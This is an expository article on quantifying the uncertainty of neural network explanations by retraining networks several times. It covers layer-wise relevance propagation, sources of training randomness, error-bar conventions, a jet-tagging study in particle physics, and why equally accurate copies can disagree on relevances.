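# Estimating the uncertainty of neural network explanations by retraining the network several times

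## Relevance scores, random training and measures of spread

A neural network is a function with many adjustable constants, called weights. Training compares the network's outputs with known answers and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The trained network turns inputs, such as a loan applicant's records, into an output, such as the probability of default. It can have millions of weights, and reading them gives little idea of why one applicant got 0.9 and another 0.2. An explainer is a method for answering that question by assigning each input a relevance score, a number for how much that input contributed to the output.

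Relevance scores describe one particular network. A second network, trained on the same data by the same program, may make almost identical predictions but have different relevances. One remedy is to train several copies, average their relevances and treat the spread between copies as an uncertainty. Agarwal, Hay and colleagues (2020) did this in *Explainable AI for ML jet taggers using expert variables* for networks that classify jets, the narrow sprays of particles produced in a collider.

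### What a relevance score is

The simplest network has no hidden layers and adds up weighted inputs. Suppose its output is f = 2x₁ − x₂, and the inputs are x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 4, so f = 6 − 4 = 2. In a linear model like this, the natural measure of an input's relevance is its weight times its value, which gives 6 for the first input and −4 for the second. *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* starts from the same observation before moving on to deeper networks.

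In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) treat positive relevance as evidence for the class in question and negative relevance as evidence against it. Signed relevance keeps this distinction, while absolute relevance keeps only the size. The choice matters when averaging over many examples. An input that contributes +6 to one prediction and −6 to the next has a mean signed relevance of 0 and a mean absolute relevance of 6.

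When inputs interact, it is not obvious how to divide credit between them. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) give the example of f = x₁x₂ with both inputs equal to 1. They apply Integrated Gradients, an explainer that follows a straight line from a reference input to the actual one and adds up each input's effect along the way. With the reference (0, 0), each input gets ½. With (1, 0), the first input gets 0 and the second gets 1. Both answers are valid because they compare the prediction with different things. Sarpong and Commey conclude that relevances have meaning only relative to the assumptions behind them. Comparing copies of a network therefore requires using the same explainer with the same settings for every copy, or the spread will include differences that don't come from the networks.

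SHAP, another widely used explainer, scores an input by how much the output changes when that input is added to those already present, averaged over every order in which the inputs could be added. The number of subsets in the exact calculation doubles with each extra input, so SHAP programs for neural networks usually approximate it by sampling, filling in the absent inputs from a background set of examples.

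### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced, carries the weight-times-value idea into networks with hidden layers. The procedure takes the output (for a classifier, usually the raw score before its conversion into a probability) as the relevance of the output neuron and passes it back one layer at a time. At each step it divides a neuron's relevance among the neurons below in proportion to what each of them fed in:

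$$R_j=\sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{z_k}\,R_k,\qquad z_k=\sum_j a_j w_{jk}+b_k$$

Here $a_j$ is the activation (output) of neuron j, $w_{jk}$ is the weight on its connection to neuron k in the layer above, $b_k$ is the bias (a constant added to neuron k's inputs), and $R_k$ is the relevance of neuron k from the previous step. Neuron j usually feeds several neurons, so the outer sum adds the shares of relevance it receives from each.

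As an example, a small network has inputs 1 and 2, no biases, and two hidden neurons, A and B, that pass positive sums on unchanged. A computes 2·1 + 1·2 = 4, and B computes 3·1 − 1·2 = 1. The output is 1·4 + 2·1 = 6. In the backward pass, A receives a relevance of 4 and B a relevance of 2. The two inputs contributed equally to A, so each receives 2 from it. They contributed 3 and −2 to B, which sum to 1, so B's relevance of 2 splits into 6 and −4. In total, the first input has a relevance of 8 and the second −2.

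These add up to 6, the output. Under the conservation property, the relevances in every layer have the same total, so the input relevances sum to the output.

In practice the rule needs a repair. If the contributions to a neuron nearly cancel, $z_k$ is close to zero, and for a given $R_k$ the quotient can grow without limit. The epsilon rule therefore pushes the denominator away from zero by a small constant:

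$$R_j=\sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{z_k+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_k)}\,R_k$$

with sign(0) taken as +1. The price is some lost relevance. With ε = 0.1, the linear example gives 5.71 and −3.81 instead of 6 and −4, and the total falls from 2 to 1.90. *Explaining Hyperbolic Neural Networks via Geometry-Aware Relevance Propagation* (2026) gives the loss exactly for a layer without biases: each neuron loses the fraction ε/(|z| + ε) of its relevance. That is about 5% in the example, but a neuron with |z| = 0.1 would lose half.

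Biases also break conservation. If we add a bias of 0.5 to the linear example, the output rises to 2.5, but the plain rule still gives the inputs 6 and −4, leaving out the bias's contribution of 0.5. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) treats the bias as an extra neuron whose activation is always 1, which keeps its share of the relevance because it has no connections to lower layers. Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016), in *What is Relevant in a Text Document?*, avoided the loss by dividing the bias and the epsilon term equally among the inputs, which would give 6.25 and −3.75 in the example (leaving epsilon out). Without this redistribution, exact conservation requires a network with no biases and a rule that does not leak relevance, according to a footnote in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (2020).

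Agarwal and colleagues did not regard the violation as a major drawback, which seems fair for ranking inputs within one network. Comparing copies is a little different because each copy finishes training with its own biases, so its relevances fall short of the output by its own amount. Adding up each copy's relevances and checking the total against the output is therefore worthwhile.

There is also a rule that treats positive and negative contributions separately. In the notation of Agarwal and colleagues, the alpha-beta rule is

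$$R_j=\sum_k\left(\alpha\,\frac{(a_jw_{jk})^+}{\sum_i (a_iw_{ik})^+}-\beta\,\frac{(a_jw_{jk})^-}{\sum_i (a_iw_{ik})^-}\right)R_k,\qquad \alpha-\beta=1$$

where the superscripts pick out the positive and the negative contributions. In the linear example without a bias, α = 2 and β = 1 give relevances of 4 and −2, while α = 1 and β = 0 give 2 and 0. Both pairs sum to 2, just as 6 and −4 do. Conservation, in other words, is a weak constraint. Bach and colleagues warned from the start that a decomposition can satisfy it without being unique or even meaningful.

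### What is random in training

Training starts from random weights. The program then goes through the data many times, usually reshuffling the examples before each pass, or epoch. It adjusts the weights after every small batch, so the order of the data affects the result. Many networks also use dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training to prevent overfitting. *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022) lists these three sources of randomness for networks that work on tables of data. For images, programs often add random crops and flips.

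A seed, the number that starts the random number generator, fixes all of these choices but not the hardware's arithmetic. Graphics processors do not always add numbers in the same order, and because computers round after every addition, a different order can give a slightly different sum. In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021), runs on an ordinary processor with all the random choices fixed gave identical predictions, while on a graphics processor the weights drifted apart within 100 steps. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) could switch off this hardware variation, but doing so reduced speed by about 15%.

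Rounding errors in the hardware's arithmetic can make a network's accuracy vary almost as much as new starting weights do. Summers and Dinneen trained a small image classifier 100 times for each source of randomness, holding the others fixed. The standard deviation of its accuracy was 0.23 percentage points when only the initial weights varied, 0.25 for the order of the data, 0.22 for the hardware arithmetic, and 0.26 for everything at once. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) has a similar result from a much larger experiment. Across 4,000 runs of 64 epochs, varying only the initial weights gave a standard deviation of 0.158 points, against 0.160 with all sources active. After a single epoch, any one source gave 25–40% less variation than all of them together, so it takes some training for one source to produce the full effect.

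This happens because training amplifies small differences. Summers and Dinneen changed only one weight in the first layer, by the smallest amount the computer could represent. The accuracies of the original and altered networks differed by 0.18 percentage points after one epoch and by more than 10 after three. By the end of training, both had an accuracy of about 90%, but they were different networks. The same change to a linear classifier, whose error has a single minimum, made almost no difference throughout training. Networks with hidden layers have many minima of similar quality, and a small change early in training determines which one a run reaches.

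Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, confirmed this with pairs of identical runs in which they disturbed one run once. To test whether the two finished networks were in the same minimum, they looked for a rise in error along the straight line between their weights. Disturbing a single weight early in training reliably produced such a rise, but the same disturbance later did not. Summers and Dinneen found nearly the full variation in accuracy even when they held the first 50 of 500 epochs identical. The two results are compatible because the randomness in Summers and Dinneen's runs continued from that point to the end of training, whereas Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues made only one disturbance.

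Networks with similar accuracy can still differ a good deal in their individual predictions. In the image experiment, the predictions of pairs of networks that differed only in their random choices differed on about 10.7% of the test images.

### Mean, standard deviation, RMS and standard error

Suppose four copies of a loan network give an applicant's income the relevances 0.31, 0.35, 0.42 and 0.36. We write $R_m$ for the relevance in copy m and M for the number of copies, here 4.

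| Measure | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | $\bar R=\frac{1}{M}\sum_m R_m$ | 0.360 |
| Sample standard deviation (s) | $\sqrt{\frac{1}{M-1}\sum_m (R_m-\bar R)^2}$ | 0.0455 |
| RMS about the mean | $\sqrt{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m (R_m-\bar R)^2}$ | 0.0394 |
| RMS about zero | $\sqrt{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m R_m^2}$ | 0.362 |
| Standard error of the mean | $s/\sqrt{M}$ | 0.0227 |

RMS stands for root mean square, and the textbook meaning is the RMS about zero. This can never be smaller than the size of the mean, so it would be absurd as an error bar. Particle physicists often use the term for the standard deviation about the mean, and ROOT, the data analysis software of that field, follows this usage. According to the reference page for *TH1*, ROOT's histogram class, the function GetRMS returns the standard deviation, with divisor N (the number of entries), and keeps its name for continuity with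 older software. In *What is the meaning of RMS?*, a thread on the ROOT forum, a user offers the textbook formula and learns that the term has a different meaning in ROOT, and that this is common in physics. So when a physics paper gives "the RMS of the trainings" as an uncertainty, it is sensible to read this as the RMS about the mean.

The scores from M trained copies are on the whole closer to their own average than to the unknown average over all the copies one could have trained, and dividing by M − 1 corrects the variance for this. Dividing by M instead makes the standard deviation smaller by a factor of √((M − 1)/M). With four copies this factor is 0.866, a reduction of 13%, and with ten copies the reduction is 5%. If a paper reports a standard deviation from four trainings with divisor M, multiplying it by 1.155 gives s.

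The difference between s and the standard error is larger and is not a matter of convention. The spread s estimates how far the relevance in a single copy typically lies from the average. Training more copies makes this estimate more precise but does not make the spread smaller. The standard error is the uncertainty of the average. With 16 copies instead of four, s would stay near 0.045 and the standard error would drop to about 0.011. An unlabeled error bar could show either, and with four copies they differ by a factor of two.

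### Predictions, relevances and explainers

All of these formulas apply to outputs as well as to relevances, but the two spreads can differ. The four copies could all give the applicant a 0.90 chance of default, so the prediction would have no spread, while the relevance of income still ranged from 0.31 to 0.42. A small spread in the prediction therefore does not show that the relevances have a small spread. It also does not show that the outcome is certain, since all four copies could output 0.50, which makes default and repayment equally likely.

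The spread between copies of the network also doesn't show whether the explainer describes the network correctly. In the linear example, switching to the alpha-beta rule turned a relevance of 6 into 4 or 2. The switch would affect every copy in the same way, so the spread between them would not reveal it. An explainer that relies on sampling can also add its own variation. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), two runs of SHAP on one trained network and one loan applicant produced lists of the top three inputs that had none in common.

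## The procedure step by step, in the study that proposed it

The jet study by Agarwal and colleagues describes the whole procedure, from training one network several times to a rule for reading the resulting error bars. It was among the earliest attempts to explain networks that classify jets, according to *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), and physicists have since tried many other methods on such networks. Some details are missing, but anyone who repeats the procedure will face the same choices.

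### Jets and expert variables

A jet starts with an energetic quark or gluon that branches repeatedly (Budhraja, Singh and Singh, 2026, *Dissecting flavor tagging with graph neural networks*). A detector records the resulting spray of particles, and physicists have to infer what produced it. In the study by Agarwal and colleagues, the signal is a heavy particle called a Z boson that decays into a bottom quark and its antiparticle. If the Z boson moves fast enough, the two quarks fly so close together that their sprays merge into one jet with two cores, or subjets. The background consists of jets from ordinary quarks and gluons.

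Physicists traditionally separated signal from background with expert variables, such as the mass of the jet or the angle between its subjets. Each sums up the whole jet in one number with a known meaning. Networks can do better with raw data, either an image of the energy in a grid of detector cells or a list of the particles, but the relevance of a single pixel means little to a physicist. Agarwal and colleagues therefore gave their networks both kinds of input. The raw data first pass through layers that extract patterns, and the expert variables join just before the final layers. If the expert variables receive most of the relevance, physicists can explain the network's output in terms they already understand.

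### From raw relevances to an error bar

Agarwal and colleagues trained the same network four times. They do not say which random choices differed between the copies, or whether they split the data into training and test sets again for each one. If they did, the spread would reflect slightly different training data as well as the random start.

They then ran LRP on every jet. They used the epsilon rule for the final layers and the alpha-beta rule for the convolutional layers, which scan the image for local patterns. The slides of a talk by Agarwal, Hay and colleagues (2021), *Explainable AI for ML Jet Taggers*, give the alpha-beta rule's constants as α = 1 and β = 0.

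This choice affects the comparison between the image and the expert variables. Expert variables skip the convolutional layers, so only the epsilon rule applies to them. Pixels get their relevance through both rules, and with β = 0 the convolutional layers assign no relevance to contributions that oppose a neuron's activation. In the linear example of the previous section, the absolute relevances add up to 10 under the plain rule but to 2 with α = 1 and β = 0. The image could therefore have had a larger absolute relevance in the same trained network if the epsilon rule had been used in every layer.

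The remaining steps within one copy fit into a single formula. We write $R_{m,e,i}$ for the relevance of input i in event e for copy m, and N for the number of events. A group g is either one expert variable or all the pixels of the image. The mean normalized relevance of the group in copy m is

$$r_{m,g}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{e=1}^{N}\frac{\sum_{i\in g}|R_{m,e,i}|}{\max_i |R_{m,e,i}|}$$

The denominator is the largest absolute relevance of any single input in that event, whether a pixel or an expert variable. The numerator is the sum of the absolute relevances in the group, and the outer sum averages over events. For example, suppose a network has two expert variables, z and θ, and an image of three pixels, and there are only two events.

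| | z | θ | Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event 1, raw relevances | 4.0 | −2.0 | 0.4, −0.2, 0.2 |
| Event 1, divided by 4.0, absolute | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Event 2, raw relevances | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.3, −0.1, 0.1 |
| Event 2, divided by 1.0, absolute | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Mean over events | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.35 |

**Dividing by the event's maximum** gives every event a similar weight. Agarwal and colleagues did this to keep events with an unusually large total relevance from dominating the average. Without the division, the mean absolute relevances in the example would be 2.25 for z, 1.50 for θ and 0.65 for the image, and event 1 alone would put z well ahead of θ. However, the result no longer shows how strongly the network responded to an event, so a jet that it barely classified as signal counts as much as an obvious one.

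In *A Detailed Study of Interpretability of Deep Neural Network based Top Taggers*, Khot, Neubauer and Roy (2022) instead scaled the relevances to sum to 1. This keeps the signs and gives each input's share of the total, but it can produce very large values when positive and negative relevances nearly cancel. If θ had a relevance of −4.3 in event 1 instead of −2.0, the total would be 0.1 and z would get a normalized relevance of 40, compared with 0.93 when dividing by the maximum. Khot and colleagues used a version of LRP that puts extra weight on positive connections, which should make such cancellations less common.

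**Summing the pixels**, using their absolute relevances, gives the image a single score that can be listed alongside those of the expert variables. In the example, the image scores 0.35 on average, whereas a signed sum would give 0.20. The image can score above 1, unlike an expert variable, because its score adds up the relevances of many pixels, each of which can be as large as 1.

The order of normalizing and summing makes a large difference when an image's relevance is spread over many weak pixels. For example, if 20 pixels have a relevance of 0.1 each and z has 0.5, normalizing first, as Agarwal and colleagues did, gives z a score of 1 and the image a score of 4. Summing first gives the image a relevance of 2.0, which is now the largest entry, so after division the image scores 1 and z scores 0.25. The image scores four times as high as z either way, but in an average over many events,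 normalizing first gives such an event four times the weight.

**Averaging over events** ranks the inputs for the whole network, with signal and background jets combined. It can hide disagreements between copies about individual jets. If one copy gave z normalized relevances of 1.00 and 0.50 for two jets, and a second copy gave 0.50 and 1.00, both would have a mean of 0.75 and the spread would be zero. Calculating the spread for each event before averaging would reveal this disagreement. Two copies that used a variable in opposite directions would also look alike, because the relevances no longer have signs.

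Finally, Agarwal and colleagues took the mean of the four values $r_{m,g}$ for each group and used their RMS as the error bar. Because the relevances had already been divided by the maximum, if z were the most relevant input in every event for every copy, its normalized relevance would always be exactly 1 and its error bar would be zero, however much its raw relevance varied. If one copy gives z and the image raw relevances of 4 and 0.4, and another gives 8 and 0.4, the normalized relevance of the image falls from 0.10 to 0.05 although only the raw relevance of z has changed. The procedure therefore tends to make leading inputs look stable and can assign some of their variation to minor inputs.

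### A test with a known answer

Agarwal and colleagues first tried the method on artificial jets, for which they knew what information was available. They generated a million images of 16 × 16 pixels, half signal and half background. Each showed a jet with two subjets of ten particles. The classes differed in z, the fraction of the momentum in one subjet, and θ, the angle between the subjets. For signal, z came from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.03, and θ from one with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.09. For background, z and θ came from exponential distributions with means of 0.03 and 0.01. The radii of the subjets, r₁ and r₂, had the same distribution in both classes, so they could not help distinguish them.

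A network could solve the task almost perfectly from the images alone. Agarwal and colleagues then supplied z, θ, r₁ and r₂ as expert variables. These contained all the information about the class, so the researchers expected the network to ignore the image almost completely, and regarded any relevance still assigned to the image as an artifact of training.

The results largely matched this expectation. In all four copies, z and θ had the highest relevances and the radii had very low ones. The relevance of the image ranged from 0.0 to 0.1, so someone who trained only one network might have concluded either that it did not use the image or that it used it a little. Whatever the two middle values were, the four relevances have a mean between 0.025 and 0.075 and a sample standard deviation between 0.04 and 0.06, so the spread is about as large as the mean.

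The predictions showed hardly any of this variation. When Agarwal and colleagues plotted the output for jets with different z and θ, the four copies had nearly the same boundary between signal and background. Plots of the relevance of z over the same jets were broadly similar but differed in detail between copies. So even the relevance of a leading variable was not fully stable in individual regions, though its average hardly varied.

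They repeated the experiment with two networks that take a list of particles as input instead of an image. In a convolutional network, z and θ again had the most relevance. A recurrent network, which processes the list a few particles at a time and keeps a memory of earlier ones, had comparable accuracy, but its most relevant input was the particle list. Within the list, the particles' momentum fractions mattered most, and these contain the same information as z in another form. This makes it hard to call the relevance of raw data an artifact in general. When two inputs carry the same information, a network can make accurate predictions from either, and the expert variables are "correct" only in that physicists would prefer to read them.

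The relevances of the recurrent network also varied more between copies. In the journal version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues think this is most likely because the network read all the features of two particles at a time. They suggest that reading one feature at a time for many particles might work better. But the recurrent network already ran about ten times slower than the convolutional ones, and this would have needed even more computation.

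### Simulated jets

The more realistic experiment used jets from PYTHIA, a standard program for simulating particle collisions. Agarwal and colleagues selected jets with enough momentum and a mass around that of the Z boson, which left 552,000 events, again half signal and half background. The expert variables now included measures of how well a jet fits a given number of subjets, the numbers of particles of different types, and the jet's mass before and after "grooming", which removes soft radiation. Two more variables recorded how far from the collision the particles in the jet had formed. These help to identify bottom quarks, which live long enough to travel a measurable distance before they decay.

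Before training, they cut off each variable at three standard deviations from its mean and rescaled it to run from 0 to 1. This affects the relevances as well as the training, because LRP multiplies each input's value by a weight. A variable at 0 therefore gets no relevance for that jet, even if a low value is strong evidence for one class. A scale centered on the mean would instead give no relevance to average values. Every copy of the network uses the same scale, so the error bars do not include the effect of choosing it.

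Averaged over four copies, five or six variables had relevances above 0.3, about a dozen were between 0.1 and 0.3, and another five or six were below 0.1. Unlike in the artificial jets, the image as a whole scored higher than any single expert variable. This comparison favors the image because its score is a sum over up to 256 pixels. In the network that read particles, the particle list also scored higher than any single expert variable. It contained 17 features for each of 20 particles, or 340 numbers.

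In the image network, the most relevant input varied between trainings. According to the slides by Agarwal and colleagues, it was either the image or one of the distance variables, "depending on the model". In the other network, the list ranked first in every copy. A high average relevance therefore does not guarantee a fixed rank, particularly when two inputs have similar relevance.

To test whether the ranking was useful, Agarwal and colleagues trained networks with different sets of inputs and compared their AUC, the area under a curve of correct detections against false alarms. The AUC is the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen signal jet a more signal-like score than a randomly chosen background jet, so 0.5 corresponds to guessing and 1 to perfect separation. In the table, "flavor" means the types of particles and the distances at which they formed.

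| Inputs | AUC |
|---|---|
| Image only | 0.932 |
| Expert variables only, without flavor | 0.957 |
| Expert variables only, with flavor | 0.976 |
| Image and all expert variables | 0.984 |
| Particle list and the five most relevant expert variables | 0.994 |
| Particle list and all expert variables | 0.995 |
| Recurrent network, with or without expert variables | 0.975 |

With the particle list, the five most relevant expert variables did almost as well as the full set. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that these variables contain the main factors in the network's decisions and that analysts could use them to audit it. The simulation did not include the detector, so they consider the absolute values too optimistic and rely on the differences between them.

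The result gives the ranking limited support. The AUC values have no error bars, although retraining would have provided them, so 0.994 and 0.995 may not really differ. The study also lacks a comparison with five variables from the bottom of the ranking. The particle list contains much of the same information as the expert variables, and the recurrent network's AUC did not change when it received two of them in addition to the list. If five low-ranked variables had done nearly as well, the test would provide little evidence about relevance.

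### The diagnosis and the rule

Agarwal and colleagues trained copies on smaller and larger samples to check whether the copies differed because they had too little data to determine a single solution. The variation persisted with more data. They do not report the sample sizes or the spread at each size, so it is unclear whether more data reduced the variation.

Their explanation is that the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, is nearly flat in some directions. Changing the weights that govern an important variable such as z alters many predictions, so the loss rises or falls steeply and training soon finds good values. Changing the weights that govern a minor input hardly alters the loss. The loss then gives Adam, a widely used method for adjusting the weights, little information about how to set them, so they can end up with different values in different copies. The predictions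 stay nearly the same, because the loss would not be flat in a direction that changed them much.

This explanation fits the results for the artificial jets, where a little reliance on the image neither helped nor hurt. But it remains an inference, because Agarwal and colleagues did not measure how flat the loss was, for example by changing the image weights in a trained copy and recording the effect on the loss. The normalization also contributes to the pattern they want to explain, since it limits how much the leading inputs can vary.

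The researchers draw two pieces of advice from this diagnosis. The first is to train a network several times, especially when its decisions depend on minor features. The second is to trust decisions less when they rest on features of low relevance. The advice is sensible, but it concerns individual decisions, while the error bars in the study's bar charts describe averages over all events. Checking whether the explanation of a particular jet is stable would require computing that jet's relevances in every trained copy of the network.

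Agarwal and colleagues also give a rule for comparing relevances. They treat the RMS over four trainings like a systematic uncertainty, which in physics means an error that comes from the measurement method and does not average away with more data. They write that differences within this uncertainty "are not trustworthy differences". For instance, if two variables have relevances of 0.30 ± 0.05 and 0.33 ± 0.05, the difference is too small to conclude that the network relies more on the second.

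The meaning of "covered" is less clear for larger gaps. With 0.30 ± 0.05 and 0.38 ± 0.05, the error bars overlap, since one reaches up to 0.35 and the other down to 0.33, but neither bar contains the other mean. If we combine the uncertainties in the usual way for independent errors, the difference is 0.08 with an uncertainty of √(0.05² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.07, which would not cover it. Whether the difference counts as covered therefore depends on how one interprets the rule, and Agarwal and colleagues do not specify an interpretation. They also do not test how often any version of the rule leads to a wrong conclusion.

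### Details the study leaves open

The paper gives no formula for the RMS. The slides for *Explainable AI for ML Jet Taggers* and for *XAI for ML Jet Taggers*, another talk by Agarwal, Hay and colleagues in 2021, both label the error bars as the standard deviation of the relevance after multiple trainings. This confirms that they meant the RMS about the mean, but leaves open whether they divided by M or by M − 1.

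Agarwal and colleagues also don't explain why they trained four copies, and four values give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. The text describes averages over four trainings throughout, but in the journal version the captions of three figures for the particle-list network mention five. This may be a slip or a separate set of trainings. The discrepancy matters little for the broad tiers, but someone trying to reproduce the error bars would have to consult their public code.

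A bigger gap is that they did not check the coverage of their intervals, which is how often the intervals contain the true value. The true value here is the average relevance over all the copies that the same training procedure could produce. One could approximate it by averaging over a few hundred trained copies, then draw many random sets of four and count how often the mean of a set, plus or minus its RMS, contains the average over all the trained copies. The artificial jets would have suited this test because their networks were small, with about 43,000 adjustable constants in the image version.

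## Why copies that predict alike can differ in their relevances, and by how much

In the test with artificial jets, the copies made nearly the same predictions but differed in their relevances. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to a loss that is nearly flat in some directions. A network with only two weights can show how this can happen and why the difference isn't visible in the predictions.

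### Two inputs that carry the same information

Suppose a file lists each applicant's income twice, so the inputs x₁ and x₂ are always equal. The network computes f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the correct output is the income itself. Any two weights that add up to 1 give perfect predictions. Because the inputs are equal, changing either weight has the same effect on the error, so each training step moves both weights by the same amount. The difference between them therefore stays at its random starting value. A copy that starts with weights of 0.7 and 0.1 ends with 0.8 and 0.2, and one that starts with 0.1 and 0.5 ends with 0.3 and 0.7.

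Here are four such copies for an applicant with x₁ = x₂ = 1, with weight times value as the relevance.

| | Relevance of x₁ | Relevance of x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Copy 2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Copy 3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Copy 4 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Mean | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| Spread (s) | 0.245 | 0.245 | 0 |

If the relevances in each copy add up to its output, their variances across copies obey

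$$\mathrm{Var}(f)=\sum_i \mathrm{Var}(R_i)+2\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{Cov}(R_i,R_j)$$

The covariance of two relevances is negative when one tends to be high in the copies where the other is low. In the example, each variance is 0.06 and the covariance is −0.06, so the variance of the output is 0.06 + 0.06 − 2 × 0.06 = 0. The output is therefore the same in every copy, even though each relevance varies by about half its mean.

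The differences between the copies stop canceling when the inputs no longer match. If a clerk leaves the second entry at 0, the copies output 0.8, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.3. The spread of these outputs is 0.245. A spread in the relevances can therefore be an early sign that the copies will disagree on data unlike the training data.

Exact duplicates are rare, but strongly correlated inputs have a similar effect. Suppose the network trains on squared error, and its two inputs have equal variances and a correlation of ρ. The curvature of the error is then (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ) times as large when both weights change by the same amount as when one rises and the other falls by that amount. This ratio is 3 for a correlation of 0.5 and 99 for a correlation of 0.98. Training soon gets the sum of the weights right, but it corrects the split between them far more slowly and may stop before the split is right.

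The jet study's diagnosis that training settles the weights of important inputs therefore makes sense only for inputs with no substitute. In the example, only income matters, yet the relevance of both inputs that contain it varies from copy to copy.

The trade-off between relevances is harder to see when there are more inputs. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) shows that if the relevances of m inputs have equal variances σ² and a fixed total, the covariance of each pair is −σ²/(m − 1). The correlation is thus −1 for two inputs but only −0.01 for 101. Someone looking for pairs of pixels in which one gains relevance as the other loses it might find none, although the changes still cancel in the sum.

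This cancellation requires both conservation and copies that agree on the quantity the explainer breaks down. Caraker and colleagues point out that conservation makes the relevances in each model add up to that model's own output, and outputs can vary between models. The share of the output that goes to a group of inputs can vary as well. If the relevances are converted to absolute values or averaged over examples, they need not add up to that output.

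A classifier's relevances usually add up to its raw score, and two copies can give almost the same probability with different raw scores. For example, raw scores of 5 and 8 correspond to probabilities of 0.993 and 0.9997. Most people would call these the same prediction, but the relevances in the second copy add up to 60% more.

Agreement on the label alone guarantees even less. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (Black, Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) proves that two classifiers can assign the same label to every input and have completely different gradients, the slopes on which many explainers rely. The proof starts with a classifier that decides by the sign of its score, and an unrelated bounded function g. It adds a large enough constant to g where the classifier's label is positive and subtracts it where the label is negative, so that the new function gives the same labels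 as the original classifier. Because adding a constant does not change a slope, the new function has the gradients of g everywhere except in a band around the decision boundary, which can be made as thin as one likes. The theorem shows that such pairs can exist, but training need not produce anything so extreme.

### Relevance variance as an explanation of uncertainty

When the copies' predictions do vary, the variance identity can help find which inputs are responsible. Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2024) turned it into a method in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects*. They compute the relevances in every copy and then their covariance matrix, which has one row and one column for each input. The diagonal holds the variance of each input's relevance, and the other cells hold the covariances. If the relevances in each copy sum to its output, all the cells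 sum to the variance of the prediction.

To justify the individual cells of the covariance matrix, Bley and colleagues write the variance as a weighted sum of products, each the output of one copy times the output of another or of the same copy. They split each product among pairs of inputs, giving each pair the relevance of one input in the first copy times the relevance of the other in the second copy. Adding up the results gives the matrix. They divide by M, whereas the formula for s divides by M − 1.

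Take the same four copies and an applicant with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.5. The outputs are 0.90, 0.65, 0.80 and 0.65, with a variance of 0.01125. The matrix is

| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.04500 | −0.02250 |
| x₂ | −0.02250 | 0.01125 |

and its four cells do sum to 0.01125. Bley and colleagues offer two ways to reduce such a matrix to one number per input. Keeping only the diagonal gives 0.045 and 0.01125, which together are five times the variance of the prediction. Summing each row gives 0.0225 and −0.01125, which add up correctly. The negative value means that the relevance of x₂ tends to be low in the copies with a high output, so it pulls the outputs closer together.

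The diagonal of the covariance matrix measures how uncertain each relevance is. Each entry is the square of the usual error bar, apart from the divisor. Explaining why the prediction is uncertain also requires the covariances, because an input can have a large error bar and still contribute nothing to the prediction's uncertainty, as both inputs did when they were equal.

In *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026) take the diagonal as the attribution of uncertainty. They consider this valid only if the explainer is linear in the prediction and conserves relevance. They therefore accept LRP and Integrated Gradients but exclude versions of SHAP that rely on random sampling, as well as LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs for randomly altered inputs.

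Because biases break conservation, LRP often meets the second condition only approximately. If two copies agree on the relevance of every input but have output neuron biases of 0.1 and 0.5, their outputs differ by 0.4, yet the covariance matrix contains only zeros.

Another limit is that, in the linear case, an input with a value of zero gets no uncertainty, however much its weight varies across copies. According to Bley and colleagues, each cell in this case is the covariance of two weights across copies times the product of the two input values. In the jet study, the zero relevance of a variable at the bottom of its range would therefore also have had an error bar of zero.

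### A ranking that fits every copy

Many people who compute relevances want a ranking. In the four-copy example, copies 1 and 3 put x₁ first, and copies 2 and 4 put x₂ first. Caraker and colleagues prove that no ranking can get around this kind of conflict. They define three properties:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it places one input above another whenever that input has the higher relevance in the model.
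- It is stable if it is the same for every model.
- It is complete if it decides every pair of inputs, without ties.

Suppose a ranking is faithful, complete and stable. It must place either x₁ or x₂ first because it is complete, say x₁. It must then also place x₁ first for copy 2 because it is stable. But copy 2 gives x₂ more relevance, so a faithful ranking must place x₂ first, which is a contradiction.

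The proof assumes only that, for any two inputs in a collinear group, one model gives the first input more relevance and another model gives the second more. Caraker and colleagues call this the Rashomon property. They checked the theorem in the proof language Lean, and it needs no further axiom. The proof is so short because the assumption already includes the disagreement between models. It is harder to determine when the assumption holds.

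Caraker and colleagues show that equally accurate networks can rank two inputs in opposite orders if the inputs are interchangeable in the data. Swapping the two inputs' connections in any network that favors the first gives an equally accurate network that favors the second. This proves that the swapped network exists, but not that training would find it. To show that training produces each order half the time, they also assume that it treats the two inputs alike and never gives them exactly equal relevance. They describe their argument against exact ties as informal.

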